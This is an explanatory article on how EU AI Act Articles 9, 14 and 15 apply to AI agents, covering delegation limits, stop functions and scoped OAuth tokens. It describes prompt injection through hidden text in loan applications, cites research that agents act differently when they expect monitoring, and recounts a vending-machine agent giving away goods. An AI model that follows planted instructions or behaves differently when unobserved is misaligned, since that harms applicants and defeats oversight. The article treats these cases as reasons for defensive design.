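# Delegation limits and kill switches for AI agents under Article 9 of the EU AI Act

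## What an AI agent is and when EU high-risk rules apply to it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps and carries them out through software tools, with little human involvement in between. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, process invoices and sort job applications. The European Union regulates these systems under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. One of those duties, in Article 9, is to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. For an agent, this raises the questions of how much authority to give it and how to halt it when something goes wrong. Many agents fall outside Article 9, and the article does not yet apply to the rest.

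### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. On its own, the model only produces text, so a developer turns it into an agent by adding ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a context, which contains the user's instruction, a list of the available tools and a history of everything that has happened so far. The model's output may be a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, for example to send an email or change a record. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another call, or when the software reaches a preset number of steps.

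Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a parcel arrived broken. The model requests the order history, and the software fetches it from the customer database. The model then requests the shop's refund rules, followed by a payment of 40 euros. Once the payment system confirms the transfer, the model writes the customer a reply, without any employee having seen the exchange. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis for companies that build agents, lists such refunds among the typical actions of a customer-service agent. It describes an agent by five features: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, takes intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Some agents wait for a person's confirmation before every action, while others complete the whole task alone.

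One of the tools may start another agent. The model writes a task description, and the software starts a new loop with its own context. This sub-agent works on the task while the original loop continues or waits. It may run on a different machine and can start sub-agents of its own.

Agents can also supervise one another, with mixed results so far. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money over the month. Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation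 5 and ordered live fish.

The sums were trivial, as Gardhouse and her co-authors note, but the episode shows why halting an agent is harder than switching off a machine. A halt would have prevented the next order but would not have brought back the console. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup. Speed makes this worse, because an agent can issue tool calls faster than a person can read them, and several sub-agents can do so at once. Ending the original process, the running program that contains the loop, also does not by itself stop a sub-agent on another server, a job that the agent scheduled for the night, or an order already with a supplier.

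The harm can be limited before an agent acts or while it is acting. A delegation limit restricts what an agent may do for someone, by kind of action, data, amount, number or time. For example, an agent might be allowed to issue refunds of up to 50 euros, and no more than twenty a day. A stop function is any mechanism by which a person or a monitor halts an agent, and a kill switch is a stop function that ends the agent's operation at once instead of pausing it. A delegation limit works even when nobody is watching, but someone has to set it before knowing what will go wrong. A stop function can deal with unforeseen problems, but only if someone notices them in time and the stop reaches everything the agent has started. Where actions are fast or irreversible, most of the protection therefore has to come from the delegation limit.

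### Agents in the AI Act: systems, models, providers and deployers

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry in its online help desk, that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them, so the rules for both apply. It adds that people use the word "agent" for different kinds of artefact, and it calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

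There is little dispute that the Act covers AI agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of this definition, and that tool calls clearly count as influencing an environment. The Act has no separate category for agents, which they read as a deliberate choice by lawmakers who did not want to rewrite their definitions with each new architecture. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems but doubt that the rules suit them. They argue that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that the people responsible have distinct roles. An agent that picks its own tools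 and adapts as it goes fits none of these assumptions well.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models inside most agents, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act regulates the model and the agent separately, and different companies often provide them. Chapter V sets duties for the model's provider, which are stricter for models with "systemic risk". These are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and others that the European Commission designates. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. The high-risk duties, including Article 9, are in Chapter III and apply to the system, meaning the whole agent with its tools and surrounding software.

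Those duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority in its own work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, in which "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a retailer that builds an agent and runs it in its own personnel department is both provider and deployer.

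A deployer can also become a provider without building anything, for example by changing a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This is easy to do with agents. A company that buys a general office agent may need only a page of new instructions to make it rank job applicants. The original provider must then help the new one. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the amended Article 25 this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system to a high-risk use. A buyer who adapts the system anyway takes on the provider's duties without a right to the information needed to fulfil them.

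Even when they are willing to cooperate, a model's developer and its deployer know different things. The developer knows how the model behaves in general but cannot foresee every risk that a particular set of tools creates in a particular workplace. The deployer knows the workplace but little about the model.

### Which agents are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two routes into the high-risk class. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I, if that product needs a safety assessment by a third party. Article 6(2) covers only the specific uses that Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and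 justice and democratic processes.

Whether an AI agent falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A system's autonomy does not change that purpose. The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by having a person approve each result. The type and degree of human involvement can still help a provider show that a system with a listed purpose does only narrow or preparatory work and so qualifies for an exemption. When the Commission considers extending Annex III, Article 7 requires it to weigh, among other criteria, how independently a system acts, whether a human can override it and how easily its results can be reversed.

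An agent that screens job applicants, for example, falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection. In the taxonomy of Nannini and colleagues, such an agent compares CVs with the job requirements, ranks the candidates, schedules interviews through a calendar and drafts the rejection emails. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to overrule it. The tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. A system that only schedules interviews, or only sends personalised acknowledgements, is exempt under Article 6(3), which covers narrow procedural tasks and some other uses without significant risk. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects of them by automated means.

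The European Commission treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider does not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among them. The exemption for a harmless part no longer applies if the whole system influences the decision. A calendar sub-agent inside a screening agent is therefore part of a high-risk system, although the same calendar tool sold separately would not be.

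An agent for ordinary coding receives a task description, writes and tests the code, stores it in the company's repository and installs it on a trial server. None of this is an Annex III use. Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties for such an agent, and possibly duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, but they do not list it as high-risk. That would change if the provider also offered the agent to rate the programmers who work with it, because point 4(b) of Annex III covers evaluating workers' performance.

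The Annex III test depends on the kind of decision or activity a system serves, not on how much access it has. An agent that only sorts CVs therefore comes under Article 9, while a coding agent with access to a company's servers does not, even though the coding agent can destroy more in an hour and may have a greater need for a stop function. Gardhouse and colleagues see a risk that systems with significant effects in the world will remain outside the Act's core obligations.

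General-purpose agents, sold as able to do almost any office task, are harder to classify. It was long unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class simply by describing its product in neutral terms, but the European Commission says in its draft guidelines that it cannot. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. On this reading, the provider of a general-purpose agent must either meet the high-risk requirements or clearly rule out hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses in all its materials.

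This reading could still change, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are a draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026. The final version will not be binding either, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### When the high-risk duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, a few days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. The new dates are fixed and depend on how a system qualifies as high-risk.

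| Class of system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)) | An agent that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under Annex I (Article 6(1)) | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates apply to both providers and deployers, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in a summary of related guidance. Even after August 2028, only a few of the Act's provisions will apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 9 is not one of them.

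The high-risk duties no longer start on 2 August 2026, the date set by the original Act and commonly given in guides and articles from before July 2026. According to the European Commission, the transparency rules of Article 50 do apply from that date to agents that interact with people or generate content. An ordinary customer-service agent is therefore already subject to these transparency rules, although Article 9 may never apply to it.

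As of October 2026, Article 9 does not yet bind any provider. A company that sells a hiring agent today without a risk management system does not breach it, but EU data protection law, which restricts automated decisions about people, already applies to that agent. Providers must classify a system before they place it on the market or put it into service, and from the dates in the table, a high-risk system must meet the requirements at that point. A hiring agent due for release in December 2027 will need its risk management system in place before the first customer uses it.

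## What Article 9 requires, and where the duty to provide a stop comes from

Article 9 requires the provider to look for its system's risks, reduce them, test the result and repeat this for as long as the system is in use. None of its ten paragraphs mentions delegation limits or kill switches. Whether an agent needs a spending cap or a stop button depends on what the provider finds. The duty to provide a stop comes from Article 14, on human oversight, which allows exceptions. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment, so the Digital Omnibus postponed the article without changing its content.

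### The risk management process

Suppose a software company sells banks an agent for consumer loans. The agent reads each application, fetches the applicant's credit record, calculates a score and emails the applicant. It is high-risk because point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

Under Article 9(1), the company must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. Its engineers must follow the written procedure and keep following it after launch. Whenever the company connects a new tool to the agent or replaces the language model inside it, the risks change and the engineers must reassess them.

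Article 9(2) describes a continuous, iterative process with four steps:

- (a) The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
- (b) The provider estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- (c) The provider evaluates other risks that come to light through data collected after release.
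- (d) The provider adopts appropriate and targeted measures against the risks identified in step (a).

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For an agent, much of step (a) concerns its tools. Nannini and colleagues regard the provider's most basic task, ahead of classifying the agent's architecture, as making an exhaustive inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The loan agent's inventory would show that its email tool can write to any address and attach any file. The agent could therefore send one applicant's credit record to another, which would infringe the right to data protection. The company estimates how often this might happen and how badly it would affect the person concerned, then replaces the tool with one that sends fixed letters to the address on the application. In the next round it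 assesses the remaining risks, such as applicants mistyping their own address.

Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not cover money that the bank itself loses, and it would not have covered the vending machine agent's losses. A company that wants limits to protect its own accounts has to set them on its own initiative.

Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse includes use outside the intended purpose that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, the provider of a loan agent has to consider that an applicant might have his own agent apply repeatedly, adjusting the stated income after each reply. The provider probably also has to take measures against such misuse, because Article 9(5) requires it to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2. Step (d) refers only to the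 risks from step (a), so on its own it could be read as requiring no such measures.

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues say this arguably leaves out harms from emergent behaviour and from real-world interactions that the provider did not anticipate. The objection has some force, but less for agents, because a provider can prevent some of their harms without foreseeing them. For example, withholding an unrestricted email tool from a model also prevents the emails that nobody foresaw.

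Cases are harder when the deployer widens the agent's authority. A bank might give the loan agent a senior employee's password or connect it to the payment system. The provider can warn against this in the instructions but may be unable to prevent it in every installation. Gardhouse and her co-authors point out that tool access, permissions and operating environment shape how an agent performs, and they are concerned that the Act places comparatively light duties on the deployers who control them.

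Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how its measures affect one another. If a loan officer must approve each letter, fewer wrong letters go out, at least at first, but with 600 letters a day the officer will probably start approving them unread. Detailed logs help the bank reconstruct what the agent did, but they also create another copy of the applicants' financial data that someone could steal.

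### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk left after these measures "is judged acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. It does not specify who makes that judgement or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, because the Act requires an external conformity assessment only in limited circumstances, and a supervisory authority may disagree later.

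The process in Article 9 closely resembles the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. The guide defines a tolerable risk as one that is acceptable in a given context by the current values of society. By this definition, a provider's own appetite for risk cannot determine which risks are tolerable. A provider may weigh the benefits of its agent against the harm, but the people harmed, here the loan applicants, are mostly not the people who earn money from the agent. Neither the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act nor the adopted text specifies how many wrongly rejected applicants per thousand would be too many. The aims can also conflict. For example, the company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether the agent disadvantages an ethnic minority, but applicants have good reason not to share that data.

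In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann explains how precaution and proportionality shape the Act's controls. For an agent, precaution would favour withholding a tool while the evidence about its dangers is incomplete. Proportionality would count against a restriction whose burden far outweighs the protection it gives. Neither principle provides a numerical limit, so a provider has to write down its reasons and be ready to defend them.

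The separate judgement on overall risk matters especially for agents, because tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A tool that reads credit records and a tool that sends emails may each pass, but an agent with both could leak the records. Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose the agent makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 tool calls and needs 50 calls per application. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in an application is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. With 10,000 applications a year, the agent would mishandle roughly 490.

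Article 9(5) also sets an order for the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

Leaving out the free email tool or capping the number of letters per hour is a design measure, while a monitor that raises an alarm and a button that halts the agent are better described as control measures. On this reading, a provider cannot defend an agent with unlimited access by pointing to its stop button if narrower access was feasible and would have reduced the risk. The Act does not precisely distinguish design from control, and an approval step built into the software could count as either.

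When choosing measures, the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect the deployer to have. For example, a stop command that works only from a programmer's terminal is of little use to a loan officer.

### Testing, vulnerable groups and other risk procedures

Under Article 9(6), the provider must test the system to find the most suitable risk management measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the other high-risk requirements. Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions, subject to Article 60. Article 9(8) requires testing before release at the latest, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, so the provider cannot set the thresholds to fit the results.

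The loan company might require that fewer than one application in 1,000 lead to a letter containing another person's data. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need to run about 3,000 independent test applications without producing such a letter, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. It can test a stop function similarly by measuring how long the last sub-agent takes to halt and how many applications are left half-processed.

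Other parts of an agent's work are harder to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance. It must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly correct. They also cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. A good test result may therefore overstate how reliably an agent follows instructions. Testing in real conditions reduces this problem, but the letters sent during such a test go to real people.

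*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address effective human oversight, although standards and quality thresholds could work for documentation, cybersecurity and the accuracy of outputs. A technical test can establish that the stop button works, but it takes experiments with people to find out whether a tired loan officer would press it in time.

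Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. An agent that assigns pupils to schools affects minors, and its provider might require a person to approve every refusal. Minors rarely apply for loans, but a lending agent may affect other vulnerable groups, such as applicants already deep in debt, who may be less able to notice or contest a mistake.

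Article 9(10) lets companies that already run risk procedures under other EU laws combine them with the AI Act's process, so a bank that builds its own loan agent can use its existing risk department and forms. The combined procedure must still cover everything in paragraphs 1 to 9. For instance, the bank would have to extend its usual procedure for credit losses to cover discrimination against applicants.

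### The stop in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the rule on stopping a system. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch* (2025) describes human oversight of automated decisions as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

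Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

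The requirements in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not require a stop button on every high-risk system. Point (e) also joins intervention and interruption with "or", so a provider could argue that another form of intervention is enough. But a provider cannot omit the stop function merely for convenience, since Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 9 requires the provider to investigate those risks, and the findings largely determine what is proportionate under Article 14.

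If the loan agent only calculates a score for a loan officer, who decides and writes the letter, the officer can ignore a score that looks wrong. A special stop function may then add little. If the agent sends rejections and offers by itself, the next letters may be on their way by the time the officer sees a mistake, so the officer needs a way to halt the agent.

A stop function helps only if someone can use it in time. If an agent sends 2,000 rejection letters in three minutes during the night, nobody will stop it in time. The provider cannot count the stop function as reducing that risk and has to change the design, for example by holding all letters until morning or limiting how many can go out per hour. For each serious hazard, the provider therefore has to ask first whether it can remove or cap the action and, if not, whether a person would notice the problem before the harm is done.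 Article 14(2) supports this order because it gives human oversight a particular role where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements.

The Act does not define "safe state". For the loan agent, it would plausibly mean that no further letters go out, no scheduled job starts later, and every open application returns to a human employee's queue. A kill switch that ends the process at once might not achieve this. If it stopped the agent after a letter was sent but before the agent recorded it, the agent might send the letter again after a restart. An orderly halt that takes a few seconds longer could therefore meet Article 14 better than an immediate one, though an immediate halt could be better where every second of operation causes serious harm.

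Article 14(4) also requires that the people assigned to oversee the system be able to stop it, and under Article 26 the deployer assigns them. A switch in the provider's control room would not by itself let the bank's loan officers halt the agent. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a halt command and instruct the bank to make its mail server reject the agent's messages once someone has used the command.

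Article 14(5) sets one firm approval rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. No comparable rule covers loans or hiring, so the provider has to work out which actions need approval.

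The Act comes closest to requiring enforced limits in its preamble. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the passage on oversight, lists "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" among the measures to take where appropriate. A limit in software outside the model fits this description much better than an instruction in the prompt. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own, so the wording supports such limits without requiring them.

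### Automatic halts, attacks and monitoring

Software can also halt an agent without a person pressing a stop button. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. *Recital 75*, reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". The loan agent's software could, for instance, halt the agent when it requests the records of more applicants than applied that day. Somebody has to choose that boundary in advance, as with a delegation limit.

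Nannini and colleagues cite the cybersecurity requirement as Article 15(4), but the European Commission's *Article 15*, in an edition from before the July amendments, has it in paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 of that edition covers robustness, which concerns faults rather than attacks.

Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. An applicant could hide a line in a PDF that tells the loan agent to approve the loan or to email him its other files. The model might follow it, since both the document and the bank's instructions reach it as text. Nannini and his co-authors therefore want software outside the model to keep the agent's privileges to a minimum. A mail tool that accepts only the address on the application would block the email even if the model followed the hidden text.

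After release, Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, on its interaction with other AI systems. Providers use the results in step (c) of Article 9(2). For the loan agent, useful data would include refused tool calls, each use of the stop function and how long the agent took to halt. If officers at one bank approved 20,000 letters in a row, the company would have reason to doubt that anyone was reading them.

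### What the deployer must do

Many of these measures work only if the deployer implements them, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer does not have to. In their reading, providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but the deployer's general duty to follow the instructions "does not clearly extend" to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They describe the deployer's monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension when risks arise.

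The wording of the Act counts against this reading. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, in an edition from before the July amendments, requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Paragraph 3(d) of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures of Article 14. If the loan company's instructions require an officer to approve every rejection, a bank that skips the approval is not following them. Article 26(3) also counts against this reading, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that the deployer implements those measures.

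The criticism still holds in a narrower form, because the deployer's duty is only as precise as the instructions. An instruction such as "ensure adequate supervision" would oblige the bank to do very little. No court has settled the question, since the duties do not yet apply.

Article 26(2) also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who must call a manager before halting the loan agent would hardly have the necessary authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. The bank therefore needs a way to take the agent out of service, including any jobs still running elsewhere. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least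 six months, which lets the provider examine them afterwards.

### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents, because overseers would have to understand an agent's behaviour in real time and be able to halt or reverse its actions. The speed of agents is one obstacle. A kill switch with set triggers also requires someone to anticipate the events that should trigger it, and a rollback requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. They add that providers need detailed information about the underlying model to build good oversight, and that the Act does not oblige model developers to disclose enough of it.

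These obstacles are real, but they do not affect Article 14(4)(e) equally. A person can press a stop button on noticing a problem, even one nobody predicted. A halt in a safe state is also easier than a rollback, because the bank can stop sending letters without recalling those already sent. The argument about speed is stronger, because a button gives overseers little control if nobody can follow what the agent does.

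Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the law. They think the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, although applying it takes dedicated analysis, and enforcing privileges outside the model is an important part of that work. A passage of Recital 65, reproduced by DATUREX, fits this approach. It does not require providers to give a system additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider it. A provider may therefore restrict the tools without retraining the model.

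But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes during use in ways the provider cannot trace (untraceable behavioural drift). The provider then cannot show that its earlier tests still apply. External limits do not fully solve this problem, because the loan agent might stay within its permitted tools and letters and still begin to reject more applicants from one district.

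Both groups therefore expect some agents to fail the requirements. Gardhouse and her co-authors treat this as evidence that the Act suits agents badly. It could also mean that the Act is working, because a provider that cannot make a high-risk agent controllable has to reduce its autonomy or keep it off the market. This second view is persuasive for lending and hiring, where a slower agent with fewer tools is usually still useful. However, it does not address the complaint that Article 14 gives providers little help in deciding how much control is enough.

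### Draft standards and guidelines

Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity". A provider may comply another way, but must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption.

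The drafts most relevant to limits and stops are the following; "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Draft | Subject | Provision of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) |

Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, none of these drafts had entered public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The drafts were confidential and could still change. According to the same paper, prEN 18228 requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying its risk-related characteristics. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry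 vote. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing around the middle of the year, gave the same target and named the delay in the standards as a key reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

The finished standards may still leave the hardest decisions to providers. Gardhouse and her co-authors expect the standard on accuracy to offer metrics and methods but no threshold for how accurate a system must be before release. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents.

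Article 96 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also instructs the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, that specifically addressed agents or their use of tools. The amended Article 72 requires guidance on post-market monitoring, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for loan and hiring agents. Some national authorities have published their own advice. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, proposes measures for complying with Article 14. Following such a guide may help a provider explain its choices, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

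## Limiting what an agent may do: access tokens, tool rules and approvals

A delegation limit is dependable only if something outside the model enforces it. Writing "never email customer data" in an agent's prompt will probably reduce such emails, but it can't prevent them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) concludes that instructions in ordinary language are too unreliable to be an agent's only limits. A term like "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning, and an attacker can insert other instructions. Developers therefore put enforced limits in the agent's credentials, the software that carries out its tool calls, and approval steps where a person decides.

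### From a person to an agent

Suppose Anna Weber, a loan officer, asks the bank's loan agent to prepare decisions on 40 applications. The agent needs the applicants' credit records, which are on another server. The bank could let the agent use Weber's login, or give it a permanent key to the whole database. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, companies end up with one of these two arrangements if they apply today's most common authorization standard to agents without modification. If the agent uses Weber's login, the server can't tell the two apart and logs everything the agent does under her name. The permanent key gives the agent access to far more records than it needs for the 40 applications.

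That standard, OAuth 2.0, was designed to give a program limited access to someone's data without sharing their password. An online calendar can use it to read a traveller's bookings from an airline. At the bank, Weber logs in to an authorization server and approves the agent's request. The server issues an access token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do and until when. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the credit record server checks it before answering.

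The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires an issuer, a subject, an audience and an expiry time in tokens of this common format. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define fields for the acting party and the scope. The agent's token could then look like this:

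| Field | Meaning | In Weber's case |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The server that issued the token | The bank's authorization server |
| Subject (`sub`) | The person whose authority the agent uses | Anna Weber |
| Acting party (`act`) | The program acting for that person | The loan agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | The service that should accept the token | The credit record server |
| Scope (`scope`) | The permitted operations | Read credit records |
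| Expiry (`exp`) | The time at which the token becomes invalid | 10:05 today |

If someone tricks the agent into presenting this token to the bank's mail server, the server should reject it, because the token names a different service as its audience. The issuer normally signs the token, so the agent cannot add "change credit records" to the scope without invalidating the signature. But many tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires.

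The acting-party field shows that the agent is acting on a person's behalf (delegation) rather than as that person (impersonation). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, recommends that every token used for delegation name both the person and the agent. The server can then log who authorised an action and which agent performed it. It can also refuse the agent actions it would allow Weber herself.

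South and colleagues would add more information about the agent. In their design, the user has an ordinary ID token and the agent has its own, which can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both and sets the scope and expiry time. They give the example of a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal gives the agent access to every record, including a video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the agent had presented a token listing this limitation, the portal could have asked for a human review.

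Access tokens do not limit an agent, such as OpenAI's Operator, that works through a web browser in the user's logged-in session. The agent clicks the same buttons as the user, so the website treats it as the user and applies the user's full rights. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats these agents as a gap in current authorization methods. A provider who wants enforceable limits on a high-risk system therefore has good reason to connect the agent through APIs instead.

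### From the agent to a sub-agent

The loan agent now starts a sub-agent to collect the credit records. It could pass on its own token, but the sub-agent would then hold all the rights in that token and the log would not distinguish the two. Under RFC 8693 it can exchange the token for a new one:

1. The loan agent sends the authorization server a token that represents Weber and another that identifies the sub-agent.
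2. It specifies the service that the sub-agent will use and the scope it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens. It can also check a field in Weber's token, `may_act`, that names who is allowed to act for her.
4. The server issues a new token with Weber as the subject and the sub-agent as the current actor. The loan agent appears inside that field as an earlier actor.

Each hand-over should pass on less authority. Weber may read and change the records of all the bank's customers. The loan agent needs to read 40 of those records and send 40 letters. The sub-agent needs to read the 40 records for a few minutes and does not need to send anything. If its access is limited accordingly and one record contains a hidden instruction to email the others to a stranger, the sub-agent has no credential that the mail server would accept.

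RFC 8693 allows this narrowing but leaves it to the authorization server's policy. The loan agent can also request too much access by mistake. If it requests "read" and "write" for both the credit server and the mail server, the request covers all four combinations, including permission to change credit records. Using separate tokens for reading records and sending letters avoids this.

The list of earlier actors is more useful for investigating an incident than for preventing one. Under the standard, a service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. The credit server therefore may not refuse a request because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain. The authorization server has to refuse instead, when it is asked to issue the token.

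Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder create a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. An agent can then delegate quickly to many sub-agents, even across companies. But the issuer may not know which copies exist and has no simple way to withdraw them. A central exchange is slower but makes tokens easier to revoke.

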